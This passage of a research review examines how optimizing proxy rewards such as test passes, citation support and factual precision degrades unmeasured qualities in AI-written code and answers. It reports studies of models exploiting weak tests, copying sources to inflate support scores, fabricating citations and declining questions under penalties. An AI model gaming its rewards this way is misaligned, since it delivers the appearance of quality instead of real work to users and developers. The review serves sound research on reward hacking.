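| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, while utility rises to 20 and then drops below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this with sensitivity, the utility gained by spending a little more of the resource on one attribute. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, moving a small amount of resource from diversity to revenue adds utility at a rate of 1/2 through revenue and lowers it at a rate of only 1/14 through diversity. Once all four attributes reach 5, the gain and loss are equal. By the fourth row the rates have reversed, and each further step loses about seven times as much utility as it gains.

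If the designers had started in the middle row, with everything balanced, utility would have fallen from the first step. They couldn't have determined which case they were in by monitoring the proxy.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one, and optimized each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

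Their explanation is geometric. They represent each way of behaving as a point inside a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, moving towards higher proxy reward raises both at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can increase the proxy reward further only by moving along that face, which may lower the true reward. The 19.3% figure depends on the worlds and rewards that Karwowski and colleagues chose, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models. But in their experiments, a fall in true reward was far from inevitable, even under strong optimization of an imperfect proxy.

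### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation of when proxies fail. The condition is too weak in one way, because it can hold even when optimizing the proxy makes the person better off. His example has two attributes, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero. Utility is x + y, the resources allow any state in which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and the proxy is x alone. Compactness holds, and full optimization leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each attribute, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each, because y can fall by only 2 while x rises by about 2.25.

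In another way, the condition is too strong. It excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible level, because a person at that level could keep losing an attribute forever without her utility falling any further. Many things people value have such a level. For example, once code is so tangled that a colleague has to throw it away, more tangling can hardly make it worse. Optimization could still do harm by making the code that tangled in the first place.

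Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best possible state has at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its minimum. Fully optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. His example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. If any number of papers of minimal significance would be worse than the present situation, the policy will eventually make things worse than they are now.

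Actual Balance is easier to judge than compactness, because people compare the present with just one kind of bad outcome. It is sufficient for failure but not necessary. In the recommender example, the best state with no diversity and the best state with no well-being each have a utility of 17.3. The starting state in the table has a utility of only 16, so it doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, but optimizing the proxy still reduces utility to 14.1.

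### Do the premises fit a model in training?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep resources fixed, but training can make a model more capable, so it can fit better code and a better explanation into the same number of words. This added capability can keep total utility from falling even when the unmeasured qualities do. If the limit in the recommender example doubled from 100 to 200, fully optimizing the two measured attributes would set each to 10. Utility would be 20, as high as the best balance under the old limit, but diversity and well-being would still be zero.

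The theorems also require every attribute to use up resources, but good design sometimes saves resources. For example, an import function that uses the project's existing date parser is shorter than one that contains a second copy, so making the design worse in this way would free no space for anything else. This case corresponds to complementary tasks in the model of the teacher's effort.

Both theorems describe where optimization ends but not how quickly it gets there, which Neth regards as their most important limitation. Developers stop training after a certain number of steps, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop optimization much earlier. Moderate optimization might end anywhere in the recommender table, including at its highest point.

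Theorem 1 also assumes that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes, which isn't true of a pass/fail check. In the proof, the robot gives up an attribute the proxy omits in order to raise its score. Once a function passes every test, its score can't go any higher, so a model gains nothing by dropping a clear explanation from its answer. The model does gain if the developers reward speed, penalize length, or add harder tests that take more code to pass.

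The proxies in these theorems also ignore the missing attributes. A test suite doesn't score readability, but it can still favour readable code if such code passes more often. Neth points out that Theorem 1 applies even to a proxy that only correlates with what people want, because the proof requires only that the proxy increase with the attributes it includes. Such correlations can disappear under strong optimization, as they did for the fast, unreadable functions. In training that stays near the starting model, an unchecked quality keeps improving only while its covariance with the score is positive.

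### Proxies that include every attribute

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the attribute model to the case where developers try to avoid the problem by adding a score for each missing quality. Its "tradeoff proxy" rises with every attribute a person values but may exchange one for another at the wrong rate.

The result depends on the frontier, the set of possible states in which raising one attribute requires lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that when the set of possible states is bounded, a tradeoff proxy can reduce a person's utility to a given level or lower if and only if some state on the frontier gives her utility that low. They describe an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One end of the frontier is the state in which the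 restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies no customers. A proxy can value both attributes and still have this state as its optimum.

In the recommender example, the worst state on the frontier puts everything into one attribute and has a utility of 10. A badly chosen proxy that includes all four attributes can therefore end below the 14.1 that results from leaving two of them out. Milder errors reduce utility much less. If a proxy adds up all four but gives diversity and well-being half the weight of the others, the optimum is about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement quality and 3.2 each for diversity and well-being. Utility is then 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. Giving diversity and well-being only a tenth of the weight of the others still yields 15.5.

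This tolerance comes from the curve of the frontier, where gaining the last bit of revenue means giving up a lot of diversity. If the four attributes instead shared a fixed total of 20 points, optimizing the half-weight proxy would put every point into revenue and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being would end at zero, as if the proxy had left them out.

Cross and colleagues found that reaching the worst of all possible states, rather than just the worst on the frontier, requires an unusual set of possibilities. Their theorem shows only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. Estimating how often training would produce one requires knowing how likely each proxy is, a question they leave to future work.

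## What happens to code when passing tests is the reward?

Code is a good place to look for gaps, neglect and damage, because a program can run the tests and experienced programmers can judge the same code by their own standards. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models' test scores with a second measure of quality. Much less comes from following one model through training.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

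METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, studied patches (proposed code changes) written by AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files on their own. The agents wrote the patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects, with tests taken from each project's history. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the problems. The agents ran on five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

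The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that some of their refusals were matters of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

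Both figures are based on the assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 27 problems, and the maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one of them. METR also tried a more lenient standard. The maintainers rated how close each patch came to being acceptable, and METR counted a patch as a success if it got at least 80% of the way, as about 85% of the human patches did. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

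Maintainers' main reasons for refusing a patch were that it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only poor code is a failure of coverage. If a patch passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests are inaccurate, and better tests could catch it. The 24-point difference includes refusals for all three reasons, so it overstates the gap in code quality alone.

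The reasons for rejecting patches also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, patches whose only fault was poor code replaced many of the failures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models.

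METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems in the agents' patches, and it doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable ones. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

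There is little evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of ways to improve AI-written code, reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. METR's earlier study doesn't show how maintainers would judge patches from those newer systems.

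### Code that agents have to extend

The human patches in METR's study changed only about 17 lines on average, but poor structure does more harm in a larger program that someone has to keep extending. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier code.

The benchmark consists of 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints it adds support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally support for three more languages. If the agent writes its first version for Python alone, it has to rewrite much of the program later. At each checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but it never sees the tests.

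Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of poor structure. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in overly complex functions:

weight of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = weight of all functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which increases with every condition and loop. Erosion weights each function by its complexity times the square root of its line count, then takes the share of the total weight that lies in functions above a complexity threshold. Suppose an import program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 12 × 10 = 120 and each small one weighs 3 × 5 = 15, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. If a programmer split the large function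 into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would drop to zero because neither would exceed the threshold. Because the measure is so sensitive to functions near the threshold, a single value is less informative than an average over many programs.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a loop that rebuilds a list when a built-in filter would do. A line that meets both criteria counts only once.

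None of the 15 models completed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best model passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose from start to finish in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity in 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The function handled each of seven command-line options with its own pair of nearly identical branches, though one shared helper function could have handled them all.

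Programs written by people can decay too, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each one's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
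| Share of histories with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

Comparing levels is more informative than comparing speeds, because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while a step in a human repository is the interval between two sampled commits, which may contain more or less work. Comparing levels still requires caution, because Orlanski and colleagues based their patterns of wasteful code partly on verbose code they had observed, which may make agents' code look worse, and many of the human repositories are mature projects rather than small tools. But the increase in agents' verbosity doesn't depend on those patterns. Their density grew by only 0.3% over the course of a problem, while duplication grew by 96%.

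The rising erosion shows that test scores can miss a growing problem, because an agent can pass the current tests with code that makes the next feature harder to add. It can't show that training made the models worse at designing code, since their weights stay fixed from one checkpoint to the next and only the programs change.

### Asking for better structure

If an agent writes poor code only because nobody asked for better, a prompt should fix much of the problem. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a prompt that listed the kinds of verbose and overbuilt code to avoid. In the detailed results, average erosion fell by 34.3% to 57.6%, depending on the model, and verbosity by 27.5% to 35.6%. (The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to a third.) These models could therefore write better-structured code than they did by default.

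The prompt mostly lowered the starting level and did little to slow the decline afterwards. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompt also reduced correctness, lowering the share of checkpoints at which an agent passed every test by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The share didn't change for GPT-5.3 Codex, but it fell from 14.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.5 (from 29 checkpoints to 18). For GPT-5.5, structure and correctness behaved like substitutes, in the sense used for the teacher's two tasks, though a difference of 11 checkpoints is weak evidence for this.

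Kadam got a less encouraging result from a general instruction to write good code. On all four models tested, adding it to a single request increased the number of maintainability problems found by code analyzers, which are programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Orlanski and colleagues named specific faults in programs that grew over many steps, while Kadam used short tasks whose wording already asked for qualities such as readability, so the extra instruction had less to add.

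### Working code that attackers can exploit

Ordinary tests also often miss security flaws. A login page can accept the right password and reject the wrong one, yet let an attacker read the whole customer database by entering a carefully constructed username. The page would still pass a test suite that includes only ordinary usernames.

Researchers can measure this gap by attacking programs that work. In BaxBench, a benchmark of server applications, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that passed the functional tests, according to Kadam. SusVibes applies a similar idea to changes in real projects. Kadam ran ten leading models of 2026 on it, and each model's pass rate across tasks was 38 to 44 percentage points higher for the functional tests than for the security tests. In earlier SusVibes results, most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request hinted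 at the vulnerability, which suggests that warnings are not enough.

Kadam found a smaller loss for readability and related qualities on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code with a written rubric covering readability, documentation and modularity as well as function. The same ten models lost between 1.25 and 7.59 points there for poor quality. The figures show that the size of a gap depends heavily on which missing quality is measured, but not that readability is the lesser problem, because a rubric score and a pass rate for security tests are on different scales.

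Much of security can be checked, unlike whether a function is worth writing. Developers can extend the test suite's coverage by adding attacks. They also have to keep the functional tests because, as Kadam points out, a program that does nothing is trivially secure.

### Speed during training on correctness

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, measured how the speed of models' programs changed during training. They trained models on about 1,000 programming-contest problems with a reward that depended only on passing the tests. They timed the models' programs on 302 other problems and ranked each program against human solutions to the same problem. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

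| Share of programs | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| Correct and at least as fast as the median human solution | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Correct and among the fastest 30% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model wrote more correct programs, but the number of fast ones did not increase. Correct programs slower than the median (the first row minus the second) rose from 27.0% to 33.7%, which accounts for the entire increase in correct programs. The share of correct programs that reached the median speed fell from 45% to 39%.

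This looks like neglect of speed. The declines in the last two rows are too small to establish damage, since repeated training runs of two other models could differ by about 1.6 to 2 points by chance. Chambon and colleagues also began the comparison after 1,000 steps, because the earliest steps mostly teach the model the expected format. The figures therefore don't show how fast the model's programs were before reinforcement learning.

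After training on correctness, a smaller share of the model's correct programs were fast. Chambon and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the model forget some of the efficient solutions it used to find. The share could also have fallen if the model gained most on hard problems, where its correct solutions were usually slow. This could happen even under idealized training with a pass/fail reward, which doesn't change the mix of passing answers to any one problem.

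The model could write faster programs when it was rewarded for speed. In another run, it earned the full reward only if its program was correct and fast compared with human solutions. After 10,000 steps, 55.7% of its programs were correct, and 39.6% were both correct and at least as fast as the median. On these problems, the model could gain speed without losing correctness. But on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of contest problems, the model trained for speed was correct 49.1% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the model trained only on correctness.

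Better tests helped even without a reward for speed. When Chambon and colleagues added more correctness tests and tests with large inputs, 28.7% of the model's programs were correct and at least as fast as the median. A slow program is more likely to run out of time on a large input, so the new tests probably rejected some slow programs that the old ones would have passed.

### Weak tests and hardened tests

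Tests can also reward incorrect programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two sets of tests used to train and evaluate coding agents, one of them SWE-bench Verified. For 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one incorrect solution. Such a test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors don't average out over training as random errors might.

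Zhang measured the effect of such errors by changing only the tests. The experiment used a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250 short Python problems. One group of training runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a hardened suite of about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests and preregistered the main comparisons.

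The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but they hardly affected what the model learned. On problems outside the training set, the model trained with the hardened tests did only 0.20 points better. The upper bound on that advantage was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Real errors in the code explain part of the inflation. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the hardened ones, and about 48% contained real errors. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the tests themselves. Zhang decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. For two other small models, the shares with real errors were 45% and 63%.

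The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and their share of its output didn't grow during training. This is consistent with training that occasionally rewards old mistakes and teaches few new ones. Zhang limits the claim to small models and short training, and a more capable model trained for longer might find weaknesses in the tests that it never found before training. The result also covers only accuracy, since neither suite measures how well the code is structured.

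### What studies of training leave out

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the maintainability, speed or security of AI-written code. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one the technique targeted. Of the 124 studies that trained the model, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality besides correctness and the target. A typical study of training for speed therefore checks whether the faster programs still work, but not whether they are still readable.

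These counts are approximate. Kadam used a language model to select studies and extract their results, then reviewed its decisions. An engineer independently coded a sample of the entries and disagreed with about a fifth of them on whether the effect was positive or negative.

The missing measurements matter because reinforcement learning is known to have side effects. It can make a model's answers longer and teach the model to exploit its tests. Kadam found no study that measured either as an effect on code quality.

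A direct test of whether training that rewards only passing tests harms code design would score the design of one model's code before and after that training. METR and Orlanski and colleagues studied finished models, Chambon and colleagues tracked speed, and Zhang measured correctness, so none of them made this comparison.

Kadam's own training experiment comes closer. It trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding programs that passed the tests and triggered no analyzer warnings. A model judge rated the trained versions' code slightly higher than the originals', although for one of the two the difference was well within the margin of error. Because the reward included the analyzer's maintainability check, the experiment can't show what would have happened to design if the models had been trained on tests alone.

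### Optimizing a code analyzer

A developer can also apply an analyzer after training, when the model writes an answer. Kadam compared several ways to do this, giving each the same number of model calls. In the analyzer loop, the model revises its code in response to warnings, and a revision replaces the old version only if it has fewer warnings and still passes the available tests. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several independent answers, and a program discards those that fail the available tests and keeps the one with the fewest weighted warnings. For Gemma 4 31B, the ranking of the methods depended on the measure used.

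| Method | Maintainability problems per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 3.74 |
| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 |
| Best of four answers | 19.2 | 4.48 |

On all four models in the main experiment, the loop removed the most problems by the analyzers' count, but the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, preferred the best of four answers. The loop still generally helped, since the judge rated its code above a single answer on three of the models. An analyzer covers only some aspects of maintainability, so a model can clear its warnings one by one without making the code much easier to read.

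The loop's effect on correctness is less certain. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark, the share of Gemma 4 31B's programs that passed the hidden tests fell from 96.1% to 86.1%. There was no such loss on contest problems published after the model's training data ended. That data probably included HumanEval+ problems, and a score so near the maximum can fall much further than it can rise.

Best-of-n sampling was hard to beat. Kadam compared it with quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, review by a second model, and retrieved examples, using four measures that were not used to select samples. Each technique was significantly better than best-of-four in at most 3 of 16 comparisons. In a broader trial of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, only one beat best-of-n by more than the margin of error on the quality it targeted, about as many as chance would produce.

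Much of the reported improvement of such techniques over a single answer may therefore come from giving the model more attempts. Best-of-n is also limited because the tests and warnings it relies on are only a partial check. As the number of samples rose, the chosen answers had fewer maintainability problems, but on both Gemma models they passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests.

### Stronger models and cleaner code

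In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed every test at more checkpoints than any other model, and its code also had the lowest erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32). This is the opposite of what one might expect if training on tests usually damaged design.

Among the other models, test results and code structure don't always improve together. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 each passed every test at 10.7% of checkpoints, but Kimi's erosion was 0.76 and GPT-5.4's was 0.51. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7. The increase for Claude is small compared with the variation between programs, but it shows that newer models don't automatically write better-structured code.

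Kadam found a more consistent pattern across thirteen models available in October 2026. Models that solved more new contest problems had fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (correlation −0.96) and did better on two security benchmarks (correlations 0.95 and 0.97). On larger tasks in real repositories, the models that solved more problems also produced code with lower erosion on SlopCodeBench.

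These correlations are evidence against the idea that progress on tests has to come at the expense of design. They don't isolate the effect of a test-based reward, because stronger models also differ in size, data and the rest of their training, and their developers may have rewarded code quality as well. If rewarding these models for passing tests did harm their designs, other improvements outweighed the harm.

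Among answers to a single problem, whether code passes its tests may have little to do with how well it is structured. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which the correlation between correctness and structural quality was only 0.075. If a model's different answers to the same request show a similarly weak relationship, training that stays close to the starting model would leave structure roughly unchanged, and the improvement across generations would need another explanation.

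Skill at solving contest problems correlated only weakly with writing efficient code (0.22 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another). But when a benchmark explicitly asked agents to make existing programs faster, the models that were better at general programming tasks also did better. Strong models seem able to write fast code when speed is the task, but they don't reliably do so when a slower program would also pass.

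## What happens to written answers when citations and facts are the reward?

To make a research report checkable, developers usually have a language model split it into separate claims. The report's citations or a web search then supply a source for each claim, and a checker, often another language model, decides whether the source supports it. The simplest score is

score = supported claims / all claims

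Suppose a town councillor asks whether a 20 mph speed limit would reduce road injuries in her town. One answer makes three claims: speed limits differ between countries, many towns have lowered theirs, and road safety depends on several factors. Sources support all three. Another answer makes ten claims. It estimates the fall in injuries, describes the two best studies, explains why they disagree and gives the cost of new signs. Sources support eight of them, but one of the others overstates its source's findings and the other has no source. Scored by the share of claims that sources support, the vague answer gets 100% and the useful one 80%. If RLVR compared just these two answers, the vague one would get an advantage of +1 and the useful one −1.

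The score doesn't measure relevance, because a claim counts whether or not it helps the councillor decide. It doesn't measure completeness, so the vague answer loses no points for leaving out the cost. It also doesn't measure how well the writer weighed the evidence and chose the sources. An answer could present a weak study and a careful one as equals, or rely on a press release when an independent evaluation exists, and still have support for every claim.

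A simpler check would count citations without opening the sources, which would make it inaccurate as well as narrow. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 versions of open models, some base and others at various stages of post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A simple preference model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi did not vary the training reward, so the study can't show that rewarding citations caused the fabrication. The post-trained models may have been better at following the instruction to cite.

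### Early systems and the 2023 audit

Early systems relied partly on people to judge the evidence. *WebGPT* (2021) used human preferences to train a model that answered questions and provided supporting evidence. In GopherCite, the system in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), a program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in its source, and people judged whether it supported the answer. The GopherCite researchers called this kind of evidence just one tool towards trustworthy systems.

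In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four commercial systems that answered questions with citations. They gave each system 1,450 queries, and 34 human raters judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Liu and colleagues stress that a fully supported statement can still be false, since a citation only lets readers check the statement's source.

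| System | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Citation accuracy and the perceived usefulness of the answers had a correlation of −0.96 across the four systems. Liu and colleagues suspected copying was the cause. A webpage nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

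This correlation is not evidence that training on citations made answers less useful. It rests on four data points and depends mostly on Bing Chat and YouChat, since Perplexity scored slightly higher than NeevaAI on both measures. The systems also came from different companies and differed in many ways besides their citations. For example, NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others declined almost none. The audit didn't measure any system before and after training or establish whether the companies had rewarded accurate citations. Raters also judged usefulness before they checked the citations, so YouChat's unsupported answers may have seemed more useful than they were.

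### Copying as a way to score well

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured models before and after training. The models used retrieved passages to answer questions, and the reward was the share of sentences in their answers that a separate model judged the passages to support.

Before training, the sentences that the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words lacked support 3.7 times as often as the sentences it copied. If r is the share of copied sentences in an answer, then

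score = support rate of own sentences + r × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

A model can raise the share of its sentences that the source passages support by copying from them. If the passages support 80% of the sentences it writes itself and 98% of those it copies, the average is 80% when it copies nothing and 89% when it copies half. For every model and dataset that Pham and colleagues examined, answers that copied more earned a higher reward than other answers to the same question. This kind of positive covariance between a behaviour and reward leads training to reinforce the behaviour.

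The table shows how training changed Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers. Exact match, which was not part of the reward, measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Supported share only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
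| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers lost much of the information readers needed. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced this damage but did not prevent it. A penalty for copying taught the model to decline most questions.

Pham and colleagues ran each of these methods only once per model and used models of at most 9 billion parameters, which limits the evidence. But with the KL penalty, exact match fell on all four models they trained, by 0.6 to 10 points. Across the four models and five datasets, two model judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' only about 43% to 44% of the time, counting a tie as half.

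Their remedy still gives a sentence no credit if the passages don't support it, but now also gives none if at least half of the sentence is copied or if it adds nothing to the question. Training also gives each sentence its own advantage, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from appearing in a high-scoring answer. In the median case, this method reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. The two judges preferred its answers to the original models' 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, so overall quality stayed about the same. However, the trained models became less likely to decline questions that couldn't be answered from the passages.

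### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

In that experiment the models had the source passages in front of them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer from memory, which leaves it no passages to copy. At Meta, they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on its own most accurate answers. They then used group relative policy optimization with the reward

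reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

Here T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number that a web search supports. The first term rewards factual precision and the second rewards detail. Preference is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use this term to reward relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count.

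The researchers tested several combinations on six sets of questions that require long factual answers. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answer over the original model's.

| Training | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
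| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can make answers shorter and less detailed, as earlier studies had found. That did not happen in this comparison, where the number of supported claims rose from 17.5 after fine-tuning to 30.0. The 1 in the reward's denominator may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. A single correct claim scores 1/2, while ten correct claims score 10/11. The reward that Pham and colleagues used had no such term, and a one-sentence answer could get full marks.

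The overall quality of the answers declined. The win rate fell from 51.0% after fine-tuning to 43.5% with the precision reward, and to 36.9% when the reward also counted detail. The model had learned to add true but general statements. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

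Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and reduced precision by only 1.6 points. The councillor's two answers show how a small relevance bonus can change which answer scores higher. On precision alone, the vague answer scores 3/4 = 0.75 and the useful one 8/11 = 0.73. Adding a detail term with a weight of 0.01 still leaves the vague answer slightly ahead, at 0.76 to 0.75. If the judge prefers the useful answer to the original model's, but not the vague one, adding a relevance term with a weight of 0.1 to precision alone puts the useful answer ahead, at 0.83 to 0.75.

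These runs differed only in their reward, so they are good evidence that leaving out relevance caused the loss. The improvement after adding relevance is harder to interpret, because the win rate is then no longer fully held out from training. Training rewarded answers that one judge preferred to the original model's, and another judge made nearly the same comparison in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using a different, stronger model for the evaluation, but they had no human raters to confirm the result.

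Other researchers have changed the factual part of the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards answers both for being accurate and for covering facts on a checklist, which would penalize the vague answer for its omissions. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, so the vague answer would earn 1 and the useful one 0. The method relies on a KL penalty to preserve the starting model's good answers. A KL penalty did not fully protect answers in Pham and colleagues' experiment, although they used a different reward.

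### Citation rewards for research agents

A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that most open agents learned from questions with short answers that a program can easily check. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) warns that a reward for the final answer alone does not catch shortcuts or invented facts. Its method gives correct answers an extra reward based on the share of criteria they meet for thorough reasoning, citations and connections between pieces of evidence.

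Shao and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter agent, DR Tulu, directly on questions that call for long reports. Part of its reward was

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citations

A citation is valid if it points to a source that the agent retrieved. A model judge scores each claim on whether the cited text is relevant and whether it supports the claim. A fully supported claim scores 1, and a claim whose cited text is relevant but only partly supports it scores 2/3. A factual claim without a citation scores 0, but a transition or summary that needs no citation scores 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses an adapted version of this reward.

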